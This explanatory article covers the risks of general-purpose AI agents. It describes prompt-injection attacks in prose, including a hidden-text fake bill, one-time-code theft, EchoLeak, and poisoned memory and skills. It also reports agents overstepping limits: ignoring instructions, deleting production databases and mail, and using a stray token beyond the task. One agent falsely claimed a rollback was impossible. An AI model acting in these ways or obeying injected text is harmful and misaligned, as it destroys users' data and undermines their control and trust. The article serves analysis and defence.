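# Risks of general-purpose AI agents that control real-world systems, and why third-party agents are restricted

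## What a general-purpose agent is and how it acts on real systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, step by step, towards a goal a person has set. For example, a chatbot asked about trains lists departures, while an agent can also buy the ticket. Many agents have one job, such as writing code or answering a shop's customers. A general-purpose agent can do many kinds of task, using whatever tools, accounts and devices its user gives it. These may include an email account, a bank login, a phone or a heating system.

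The operator, meaning whoever runs the website, bank or app, may not want an agent to use it. Some operators refuse third-party agents, which are agents made by someone other than the operator. Some AI developers, the companies that train the models, also restrict outside agent software. They usually cite safety, and critics reply that the restrictions also protect a business. To judge either claim, one needs to know what an agent does when it acts on a system, and on whose authority.

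### From Auto-GPT to Muse

Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, brought the idea to a wide audience. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The model broke a goal into smaller tasks, searched the web or wrote a file, checked the result and chose what to do next. It often repeated steps without making progress. The models of the time were weak at long tasks and had few ways to connect to other people's software.

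Agents' access to real systems improved quickly. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. A month later the company published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser on its user's behalf.

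Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw and published its first version, which had a different name, in November 2025. It is free software that runs on the user's own hardware and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and the user picks the model. TechRadar's *What is OpenClaw?* lists some of its abilities, including reading and writing files, sending messages, browsing the web and running scripts. Blick's *KI-Hummer Openclaw* collects stories from early users, one of whom sat in a meeting while his agent played eight car dealers off against each other and got $4,200 off a Hyundai. Others let it adjust their heating to the weather. These are enthusiasts' anecdotes, so they are weak evidence of how often such tasks fail. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, changed the installation process, memory, automations and security features, according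 to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

OpenClaw still suits people who are comfortable with a computer's inner workings, while Meta is aiming its agent, Muse, at everybody else. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel and negotiate a bill, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, it completes "low-risk"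 tasks without approval and can set up its own connection to any service with a public programming interface.

According to a second-hand report, gen-ai.news' *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars* (2026), Meta gave Muse its own email address and control of Mac computers later in September. Most information about Muse's abilities comes from Meta, which also concedes, as quoted by Engadget, that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

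### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action through a cycle that is much the same in every agent.

1. The harness sends the model the user's goal, some standing instructions, a description of each available tool and whatever it has learned so far about the state of the system.
2. The model writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a request for one action: a click, a command, a payment.
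3. The harness checks the call against its permission settings and, if they allow it, carries the action out.
4. The result goes back to the model, which writes its next request. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's coding agent, follows one short job through the cycle. The user asks for a fix to failing software tests. The model requests a test run and gets back three failures. It requests and reads the relevant files, edits one, and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model reports success in a sentence. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls, with the model adjusting its approach after each result. Because nobody scripts the sequence in advance, the agent can handle unfamiliar tasks, but its maker cannot list beforehand everything it will do.

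The harness is a natural place for limits because only it acts on the outside world. A programmer who uses Anthropic's toolkit can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes a similar checkpoint, where an add-on can inspect each tool call and stop it. When a call is refused, the model receives the rejection as the call's result and, Anthropic says, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The toolkit also does not limit the number of rounds or spending unless the programmer sets a limit.

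The model receives the user's order and the contents of any email or web page the agent opens as parts of one long input. A sentence that a stranger has planted in an email can therefore work as a command, a trick called prompt injection.

### Four routes into a system

Operators design one of the routes, the programming interface (API), for other programs to use. It offers a fixed set of requests chosen by the operator, such as "list messages" or "create event". The agent presents a token, a kind of key, which can carry scoped access, meaning permission for only named actions, amounts or data. With read-only access, for example, an agent can see a mailbox but not change anything in it. Meta says Muse users get this choice when they connect their email. Agents often reach an API through a connector, a small program that follows MCP. The protocol defines how the two sides communicate but does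 not enforce authentication or access rules, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). How tightly an agent is limited therefore depends on the token and on whoever wrote the connector.

An agent can also work in a browser where the user has logged in, by reading the page, clicking and typing. After a login, the site stores a session cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that identifies the account on every later request, including the agent's. The agent can then see and change almost anything the user could on that site, and on every other site where the user is still logged in. The site's operator does not have to build anything for this or agree to it. Muse has its own browser for this, which runs on Meta's servers, according to El Comercio's *Qué es Muse*.

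Screen access gives an agent even broader access, because it covers every app on the device. Phones and computers have accessibility functions that let software for blind people read out the text on the screen and press the buttons. An agent with the same permission can read the same text and press the same buttons. Where that fails, it can take a screenshot, and the model works out from the picture where to click. The agent can therefore use apps that have no API or website. It can also see anything else on display, including private messages, because encryption protects a message in transit but not once the phone shows it.

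On the command line, the agent types instructions directly to the operating system. It can read or delete any file that the user's account can, install programs, write new ones, and use any passwords or keys it finds on the disk. A harness maker can limit this access, for instance by allowing only one family of commands. According to news.at's *OpenClaw*, OpenClaw's tools can by default run directly on the user's machine with far-reaching access, and the user has to turn on a sandbox, a walled-off area where programs can do less damage.

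An agent with several routes can switch between them, so an operator that turns it away on one route may not stop it. In another story in Blick, a user asked OpenClaw for a restaurant table, but the booking site had none left. The agent downloaded speech software, phoned the restaurant in a synthetic voice and got the table.

### What 177,000 tools show

The best available count of what agents can reach covers tools that developers have published for MCP. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts 177,436 tools across 19,388 working connectors found on the code-hosting site GitHub and in a public registry. They date from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance. Human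 checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

Tools that act make up only 36% of the collection, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Among connectors from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. (A chart caption in the AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same work, has the overall figure starting at 24%.) Stein attributes the rise mainly to general tools for operating a browser or a whole computer. General tools of all sorts went from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. Reading mostly happens through narrow APIs. Agents are therefore gaining the power to act largely through general tools, where operators have set the fewest limits.

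The direction of the trend seems reliable, but the 65% figure is less certain. Downloads count installations, and nobody knows how often agents then used the tools. Only 3,854 of the connectors had download data. The method also credits each installation to every tool in the connector, so a browser connector that splits clicking, typing and scrolling into separate tools may be overcounted. The data exclude private tools and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots, and Stein acknowledges that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

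Most of this activity is still programmers' work. Software and IT tools make up 67% of the collection and 90% of connector downloads. But the number of connectors that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

### Paying an $84 electricity bill

Suppose a user has let an agent read, sort and send her email, and has stored her bank login with it. She tells it to pay her $84 electricity bill.

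| Step | What happens | Authority in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She types the request | Her instruction, which covers one payment to one company |
| 2 | The agent searches her mailbox for the bill | The email token, which opens every message she has |
| 3 | It reads the amount, the due date and the supplier's account number | The same token, though the text comes from an outside sender |
| 4 | It opens the bank's website and the harness enters her password | The password, which the bank takes as a sign that she is there |
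| 5 | The bank emails a six-digit code, and the agent finds it and types it in | The email token again, now doing duty as a second proof of identity |
| 6 | The agent checks her balance and looks for the supplier among her payees | The bank session, which shows all her accounts and past payments |
| 7 | It fills in the supplier, the date and $84 | The bank session, which would take another payee or a larger sum |
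| 8 | The harness shows her the payment and she approves it | Her consent to this payment, if the harness asks for it |
| 9 | The agent presses "Confirm" and the bank sends the money | The bank session |
| 10 | It files the bill in a folder and tells her it has paid | The email token's permission to change the mailbox |

Only her instruction and her approval in step 8 are limited to this job. The email token and the bank login could equally be used to send her savings to a stranger. Step 5 also defeats the purpose of the bank's code, which is to stop a thief who has only the password. An agent with access to both the mailbox and the password can pass both checks by itself.

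Muse works with substitute tokens in place of real passwords, El Comercio reports, so the model cannot give a password away. Once inside an account, though, the agent can still do whatever the session allows. The one-time card numbers Muse uses for online purchases go further by limiting the authority they grant, since a shop can use each number only once.

### Whose interests are at stake

The user wants the bill paid with little effort. Her bank doesn't object to that, but it will have to handle the dispute if the $84 goes to the wrong place, and it can't always tell a customer's agent from a thief's program. It may also prefer that she use its own app, where it can offer her a loan. The AI developer earns money when people use its model and shares the blame when the model makes a mistake. The harness maker decides whether step 8 happens. Each request for approval makes the agent safer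 but more tiresome to use, so a company competing for users has some reason to ask less often. The agent also affects people who never agreed to its use, such as friends whose messages are in the mailbox it searches.

One company can fill several of these roles. Meta trains the model inside Muse, makes the harness, hosts the computer the harness runs on and operates WhatsApp, where people can talk to Muse. Muse is therefore the operator's own agent on WhatsApp but a third-party agent on the bank's website. With OpenClaw, an open-source project writes the harness, which runs on a machine in somebody's home, and a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI supplies the model over the internet. A bank that objects to an agent's behavior can complain to Meta if the agent is Muse, but if it is OpenClaw, the only party the bank can easily contact may be its own customer.

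## Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can do damage even when nobody has attacked it and it has no hidden aim. Suppose the agent told to pay the $84 electricity bill confuses two payees with similar names and sends the money to a stranger. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, call this "agent failure" and distinguish it from cases where an outsider tricks the agent.

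In the documented accidents, the agent usually acted as if something false were true of the system, for example by treating a live database as a test copy, or it had lost an instruction. The damage then depended on how far the agent's permissions went beyond what the job required and on whether the system offered any way to undo the action. Stein makes a similar point about tools, that an agent that can only reason may mislead its user but can't delete anything.

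### The arithmetic of long tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest stretches of work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, have been getting longer. The 99.9th percentile of time worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median has barely changed, at about 45 seconds.

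Real agents depart from the formula, partly because they correct some of their errors. If a software test fails, the agent can edit the code and run the test again. Suppose an agent with p = 0.99 notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Then only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. However, the agent can't undo a deletion if there is no backup. The formula therefore overstates the risk of ordinary steps, but not of irreversible ones.

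Errors also cluster, because one wrong belief can spoil many steps in a row. At p = 0.99, an agent makes one error per 100-step task on average. If errors always came in bunches of ten, about 90% of tasks would contain none, and the rest would contain around ten each. The agent would succeed more often than if its errors were independent, but its failures would be much worse. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, claims that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, where a person would stop and ask for help. The cases fit his claim, but he gives no figures, and he writes for Railway, a cloud host that carried out one of the deletions below. Because errors cluster, p^n is more useful for showing why task length matters than for forecasting how often a given agent will fail.

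### Four deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a news report in the AI Incident Database. The agent was working in the development environment, where programmers try things out, but it also had write access to the live database. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

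The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement, he would have lost the data permanently. According to SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

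Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw in February 2026. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she says this had been working well on a small test inbox. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older material with a summary. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction.

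OpenClaw could run commands on Yue's mailbox, including ones that deleted mail, and it began clearing out everything old. At 6:00 PM, Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, and by 6:03 she was typing "STOP OPENCLAW". It continued until she reached the computer and killed the program. The agent later wrote that it had trashed or archived "hundreds of emails", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It is unclear whether she restored them, although archived mail stays in the account and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days. The cause is also not quite settled. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she said she may have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

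A few days later, on 26 February, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the platform on which he runs online courses. He tells the story as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a record of what it has built. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate. He put them together to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Then a series of errors followed:

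1. Grigorev had left Terraform's record on his old computer. Without it, Terraform took the cloud account to be empty and began building duplicates of everything.
2. He noticed, stopped the work and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old record to the new machine so that the agent could compare the two. The agent replaced the current record with the old one, which described the live course platform.
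4. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

The command removed the database, the automatic backups, the servers and the network. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The disaster began with a small setup mistake on a new laptop (Fortune, 2026), but that mistake would only have created a few duplicate servers if the agent had not been able to destroy the live system.

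The fourth case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. It found a token on the machine that gave full access to the company's Railway account, and used it to delete the live storage volume. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the model later wrote that it had guessed and skipped verification. This explanation is weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

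The deletion also erased the backups stored with the volume and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions made through its API were immediate. Railway has since recovered all the data, Abdelwahab says, and has given the API the same 48-hour delay.

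These accidents still happen with newer models. In summer 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a clean-up script and test that it would refuse to delete his home directory. The script passed, but the test's own clean-up step used a variable that still pointed to the home directory and deleted 700 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he recovered most of it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a possible example of clustering, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. An agent reportedly did ten repair jobs properly, but in the eleventh it mistook links for ordinary folders, followed them to the user's working files and deleted 48,218 of them.

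### What safeguards would have changed

| Safeguard | What it does | Effect in the four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The harness holds a tool call until the user consents | Would have given Lemkin and Yue the veto they asked for, and Crane a chance to spot the live volume. Grigorev saw the plan and let it go ahead |
| Sandbox | The agent works in a walled-off area or on a copy | Would have protected the live databases, provided no key to them was within reach. Little help to Yue, whose task needed her real mailbox |
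| Backups and delayed deletion | Someone can restore the data afterwards | Rescued the data in all three database cases, though twice only with the host's help |
| Spending cap | The harness stops the agent at a set cost | None, since deleting a database costs almost nothing. Caps help with runaway loops and unwanted purchases |
| Log | The system records every action | Prevents nothing, but helps people work out what happened and what to restore |

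Lemkin and Yue had both told their agents to get approval, but nothing enforced the instruction. The model may overlook an instruction in the chat, and compaction may remove it. Tom's Hardware calls the loss of Yue's instruction "borderline guaranteed" sooner or later. OpenClaw responded to her complaint by writing a hard rule into its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting. The rule is probably better than a line in the chat, but the model can still overlook it. A check in the harness works even if the model has lost all its instructions.

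Sandboxes are the strongest protection when an agent is programming, but the weakest when it runs errands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A general-purpose agent is mostly useful for tasks that it can't complete inside a sandbox, such as paying a bill.

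Backups seem to have done the most good, but they have to be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access. Grigorev and Crane both had automatic backups, and both lost access to them through the same command that deleted the database. Grigorev now keeps extra copies that Terraform does not manage, restores one every night to check that it works, and runs every destructive command himself. Railway's 48-hour delay is simpler because it protects even customers who have taken no precautions. Neither method can recall an email or a payment, so the only useful check on those is one made before the agent sends them.

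### Do people read the prompts?

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic says that users accept 93% of these requests, and that over time they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. The 93% figure does not establish this, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless. A proper test would mix requests known to be dangerous with ordinary ones and count how many people refuse them. Anthropic gives no results from such a test.

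Users' settings are better evidence. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Whether or not people read approval prompts, many of the most experienced users decide they can do without them.

Anthropic does not think experienced users have stopped supervising. They interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that they watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Data from other companies' agents built on Claude is less reassuring. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where approving every step is least practical.

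Watching an agent also works only if there is time to step in. A bad edit to a document does no harm if someone spots it ten minutes later. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. In Yue's case, repeated messages to the agent had no effect, even though Yue was watching.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It sells the agent and so has an interest in fewer prompts, but on this evidence it is probably right. The case for requiring approval of deletions, payments and messages to outsiders is much stronger, because there are few of them and each prompt has a better chance of being read. The prompt's content also matters. Grigorev approved a tidy-sounding plan, but he might well have refused a list of deletions that began with his production database.

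Anthropic has also tried using a second model to handle approvals. This classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's reasoning, which might sway it. In tests on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise switch the approval prompts off, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads them carefully.

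### Most actions are reversible, and people delete databases too

Anthropic's study gives some reason to worry less about irreversible mistakes. Only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from its customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, and the study's example is an email to a customer, which usually does no harm. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

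Still, 0.8% of a million calls is about 8,000 irreversible actions. If they were spread evenly across calls, which they surely aren't, a 100-step task would have a 55% chance of including at least one. It is also hard to tell from a tool call alone whether anyone can reverse it. Railway's customers could undo a deletion made on its website but not one made through its API, and no one could have known that from the request.

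People make the same mistakes. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, which survived because it had a backup with another company (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, 2024). That account mentions no AI agent. Grigorev calls the loss of his own database "my fault", and a tired engineer with the wrong Terraform record could have typed the same command.

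Accident counts can't settle whether agents are worse than employees. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, which gives it a reason to emphasize such cases. The count also doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because that depends on how many tasks they performed. Press reports are biased too, because journalists are more likely to cover a database wiped by an AI than one wiped by an employee.

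Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of the destructive errors made by people and by agents. Such a study would give the same tasks to people working alone, agents working alone and people supervising agents, all with the same permissions and backups. They would work on copies of real systems with realistic traps, such as an out-of-date record or a test folder that links to live files. Researchers would count destructive errors per task and measure how much each one destroyed and how much the participants recovered. They would also need to report errors per hour, because agents work so fast. An agent that makes half as many destructive errors per command as a person, but issues ten times as many commands per hour, will make five times as many errors per hour.

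## Instructions from someone other than the user

The accidents described so far involved no attacker. But an outsider may be able to make an agent delete files or send money without stealing a password, by putting instructions where the agent will read them.

### One stream of text

Prompt injection works because the user's instructions and any outside text reach the model in one long input. The harness marks where each part begins, but the markers are only more text. Developers train models to follow the user and ignore instructions in web pages or emails, and this usually works. But because the model learns this behavior from training, an attacker can look for wording that the training did not cover.

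Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor to a website could type a database command into the box for a surname, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never runs anything that arrives as data. A language model receives instructions and data together, and separating them would be hard because users often want an agent to act on what it reads. If a user tells her agent to do whatever her landlord asks in his latest email, the agent should treat the email as an instruction, but if she only wants a summary, it shouldn't. The model has to infer which she wants.

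### A false bill

Suppose a stranger emails the user who wants her $84 electricity bill paid. His message looks like a reminder from the supplier, but he adds, in white text on a white background, that payments now go to a new account. The agent finds the real bill and the fake reminder in her mailbox, and the harness copies both into the model's input. The model then requests a payment of $84 to the stranger's account. The harness allows it because the user has permitted payments, and the bank accepts it because the session is genuine. If the harness asks for her approval, she may not notice the wrong account number, because the company and amount are right and she has probably never memorized the supplier's real number.

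False bills fooled people long before agents existed, but a person can't see white text on a white page, and the agent has access to much more than one bill. A different hidden sentence might make it forward the bank's six-digit codes from the user's mailbox. Researchers at Brave, a browser maker, documented something close to this in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. According to ilSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco*, the user only had to ask for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page led the agent to fetch one-time codes from the user's email and open banking sites.

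An attacker also doesn't need to pick specific victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes it.

### The three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can write, and has some way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison has called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that can't send email but can open web pages may still leak a password by requesting a web address that contains it.

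In June 2025, researchers identified a flaw of this type in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, and named it EchoLeak. ilSoftware.it reports that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that took effect when the user asked for a summary of incoming mail. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. An agent that browses without being logged in anywhere has little to steal, and one that reads only its user's own documents doesn't read the attacker's text. The agent that pays the electricity bill can't easily avoid any of the three conditions, because a mailbox contains private data and accepts messages from strangers, and making a payment requires sending information out. The conditions also apply only to data theft. The false bill worked without any private data leaving the mailbox, because the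 stranger only needed the agent to read the text and have the power to pay.

Browser agents often meet all three conditions. Ordinary browsers follow the same-origin policy, a rule from 1995 that keeps one website from reading another's data. An agent working across tabs can carry data from one site to another despite this rule. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site.

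In August 2026 the security firm Zenity demonstrated this risk in OpenAI's Atlas browser. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, a web page caused the agent to send every contact in the user's WhatsApp account an invitation to the same page. In a second experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, but Amazon's shopping assistant completed it when Atlas asked. Zenity found more than 20 security issues in products from five companies and judged Atlas the best protected. It had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI says it has strengthened Atlas since.

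These are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reasons to publish their successes. There is less evidence of real attacks. ilSoftware.it cites Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which dates the first large-scale attacks of this kind to late 2025. They included attempts to get past checks on advertisements and to make commercial systems reveal their standing instructions, which are far less serious than emptying bank accounts. Google found that malicious content in public web archives rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this figure doesn't show how many agents acted on that content.

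### Memory and skills

An injection's effects would normally end with the task, but many agents now keep notes from one task to the next. If the false bill leads the agent to record the stranger's account number as the supplier's, the agent may pay him every month, even after the user has deleted his email. According to Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, one OpenClaw installation can serve several messaging apps, so text that arrives through one may affect what the agent does in another, and if several people share the installation, one person's poisoned note can affect the rest. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that poisoned memory was also among the attacks that four research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

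Skills are add-ons that teach an agent a new kind of job. In OpenClaw, a skill includes a text file explaining what it is for, sometimes with program logic, and users can download skills that strangers have uploaded to a site called ClawHub. A malicious skill is in one way easier for an attacker than a malicious email, because the user installs it on purpose. Someone could publish a skill that sorts bills correctly but also includes an instruction to send a copy of each bank statement elsewhere. That instruction could take effect whenever anyone used the skill. Jin and colleagues derive these dangers from OpenClaw's architecture, so their analysis shows what an attacker could do but not how often such attacks happen.

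Malicious browser extensions could also manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, according to *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

### Two weeks of strangers

Attackers sometimes don't have to hide anything, because an agent may simply do what a stranger asks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on six OpenClaw agents that ran around the clock on isolated virtual machines. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts and access to a Discord chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions. Each had an owner, the person who set it up and was supposed to be in charge.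 For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

The paper presents eleven case studies. The first seven went as follows:

| Case study | Agents and model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A stranger's secret | Ash (Kimi) | To get rid of one email for a stranger, it wiped its own mail set-up. The email was still on the provider's server |
| 2. Orders from strangers | Doug and Mira (Claude), Ash (Kimi) | Doug and Mira ran commands and transferred files. Ash handed over a list of 124 emails and the text of nine |
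| 3. Sensitive information | Jarvis (Kimi) | It refused to give out a Social Security number, then supplied the whole email that contained it |
| 4. Loops | Ash and Flux (Kimi) | Told to respond to each other's messages, they kept going for at least nine days |
| 5. Overload | Doug and Mira (Claude) | They kept ever-growing notes on a stranger, and about ten large emails put the mail server out of action |
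| 6. The developer's values | Quinn (Kimi) | Its answers on Hong Kong politics and on model censorship broke off with an unexplained error |
| 7. Guilt | Ash (Kimi) | A researcher whose name it had published pressed it into deleting records and agreeing to leave the chat server |

The other four concern impersonation of an owner, knowledge sharing between agents, corruption of an agent, and libel in the agents' community. In the impersonation test, a researcher changed his display name to the owner's. The agent noticed when he tried this in the same channel, but Shapira and colleagues still count identity spoofing among the weaknesses they found.

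Agents on both models obeyed strangers, so the problem isn't limited to one developer. They generally followed any request that didn't look harmful, even when it did nothing for the owner. Their refusals were inconsistent. When a stranger asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. The researchers also describe five cases in which the agents did not comply, including an injection broadcast to the agents and a request for help with faking emails.

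Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, for which one example is enough. They did not try to estimate how often the failures occur, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the paper. Nor can they tell whether Claude or Kimi is safer, because the two groups of agents had different owners and faced different attacks. The set-up was also unusually permissive, since few people would give an agent an unrestricted command line and then invite twenty experts to trick it. A harness that accepted orders only from the owner's verified account would probably have stopped the most straightforward of these requests, but not the false bill, because the owner herself asked the agent to read the mail.

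### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The best sources for injection rates are system cards, in which developers report the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's contain by far the most on injection. VentureBeat compared the main developers' documents as of spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, while Google published no injection test results for its Gemini 3 models.

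The table shows results for agents that work in a browser or operate a whole computer through its screen. The 2025 figures come from Anthropic's report on its browser defenses, the February 2026 figures from VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 card, and the July figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. For the 2026 tests, the table gives the results with extended reasoning switched on.

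| Model and setting | Who measured | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser (2025) | Anthropic | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts |
| Opus 4.6, computer (February 2026) | Anthropic | Up to 200 | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, browser (July 2026) | Anthropic | 10 per scenario | 31.5% of attempts, in 81 of 129 scenarios | 0.08% of attempts, in 1 of 129 |
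| Opus 5, browser (July 2026) | Anthropic | 10 per scenario | 3.7% of attempts, in 11 of 129 scenarios | None |
| Opus 5, computer (July 2026) | Anthropic, with an attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, in 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, computer (September 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 4.1% chance of at least one success | Not part of this test |

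The attacks differ from test to test, so the table doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was easier to fool than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did face the same browser test, and Opus 5 did much better. Its zero covers only 129 scenarios, though. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. According to Anthropic's September card, testers also developed the browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones, so an attacker working directly on Opus 5 might succeed more often.

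Newer models aren't always harder to fool. In Anthropic's September test of coding agents, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.3% of attempts without safeguards against prompt injection and 2.1% with them. Attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in July but 2.7% in September. One possible reason is that in September Anthropic's safety filters passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8, as they do for customers.

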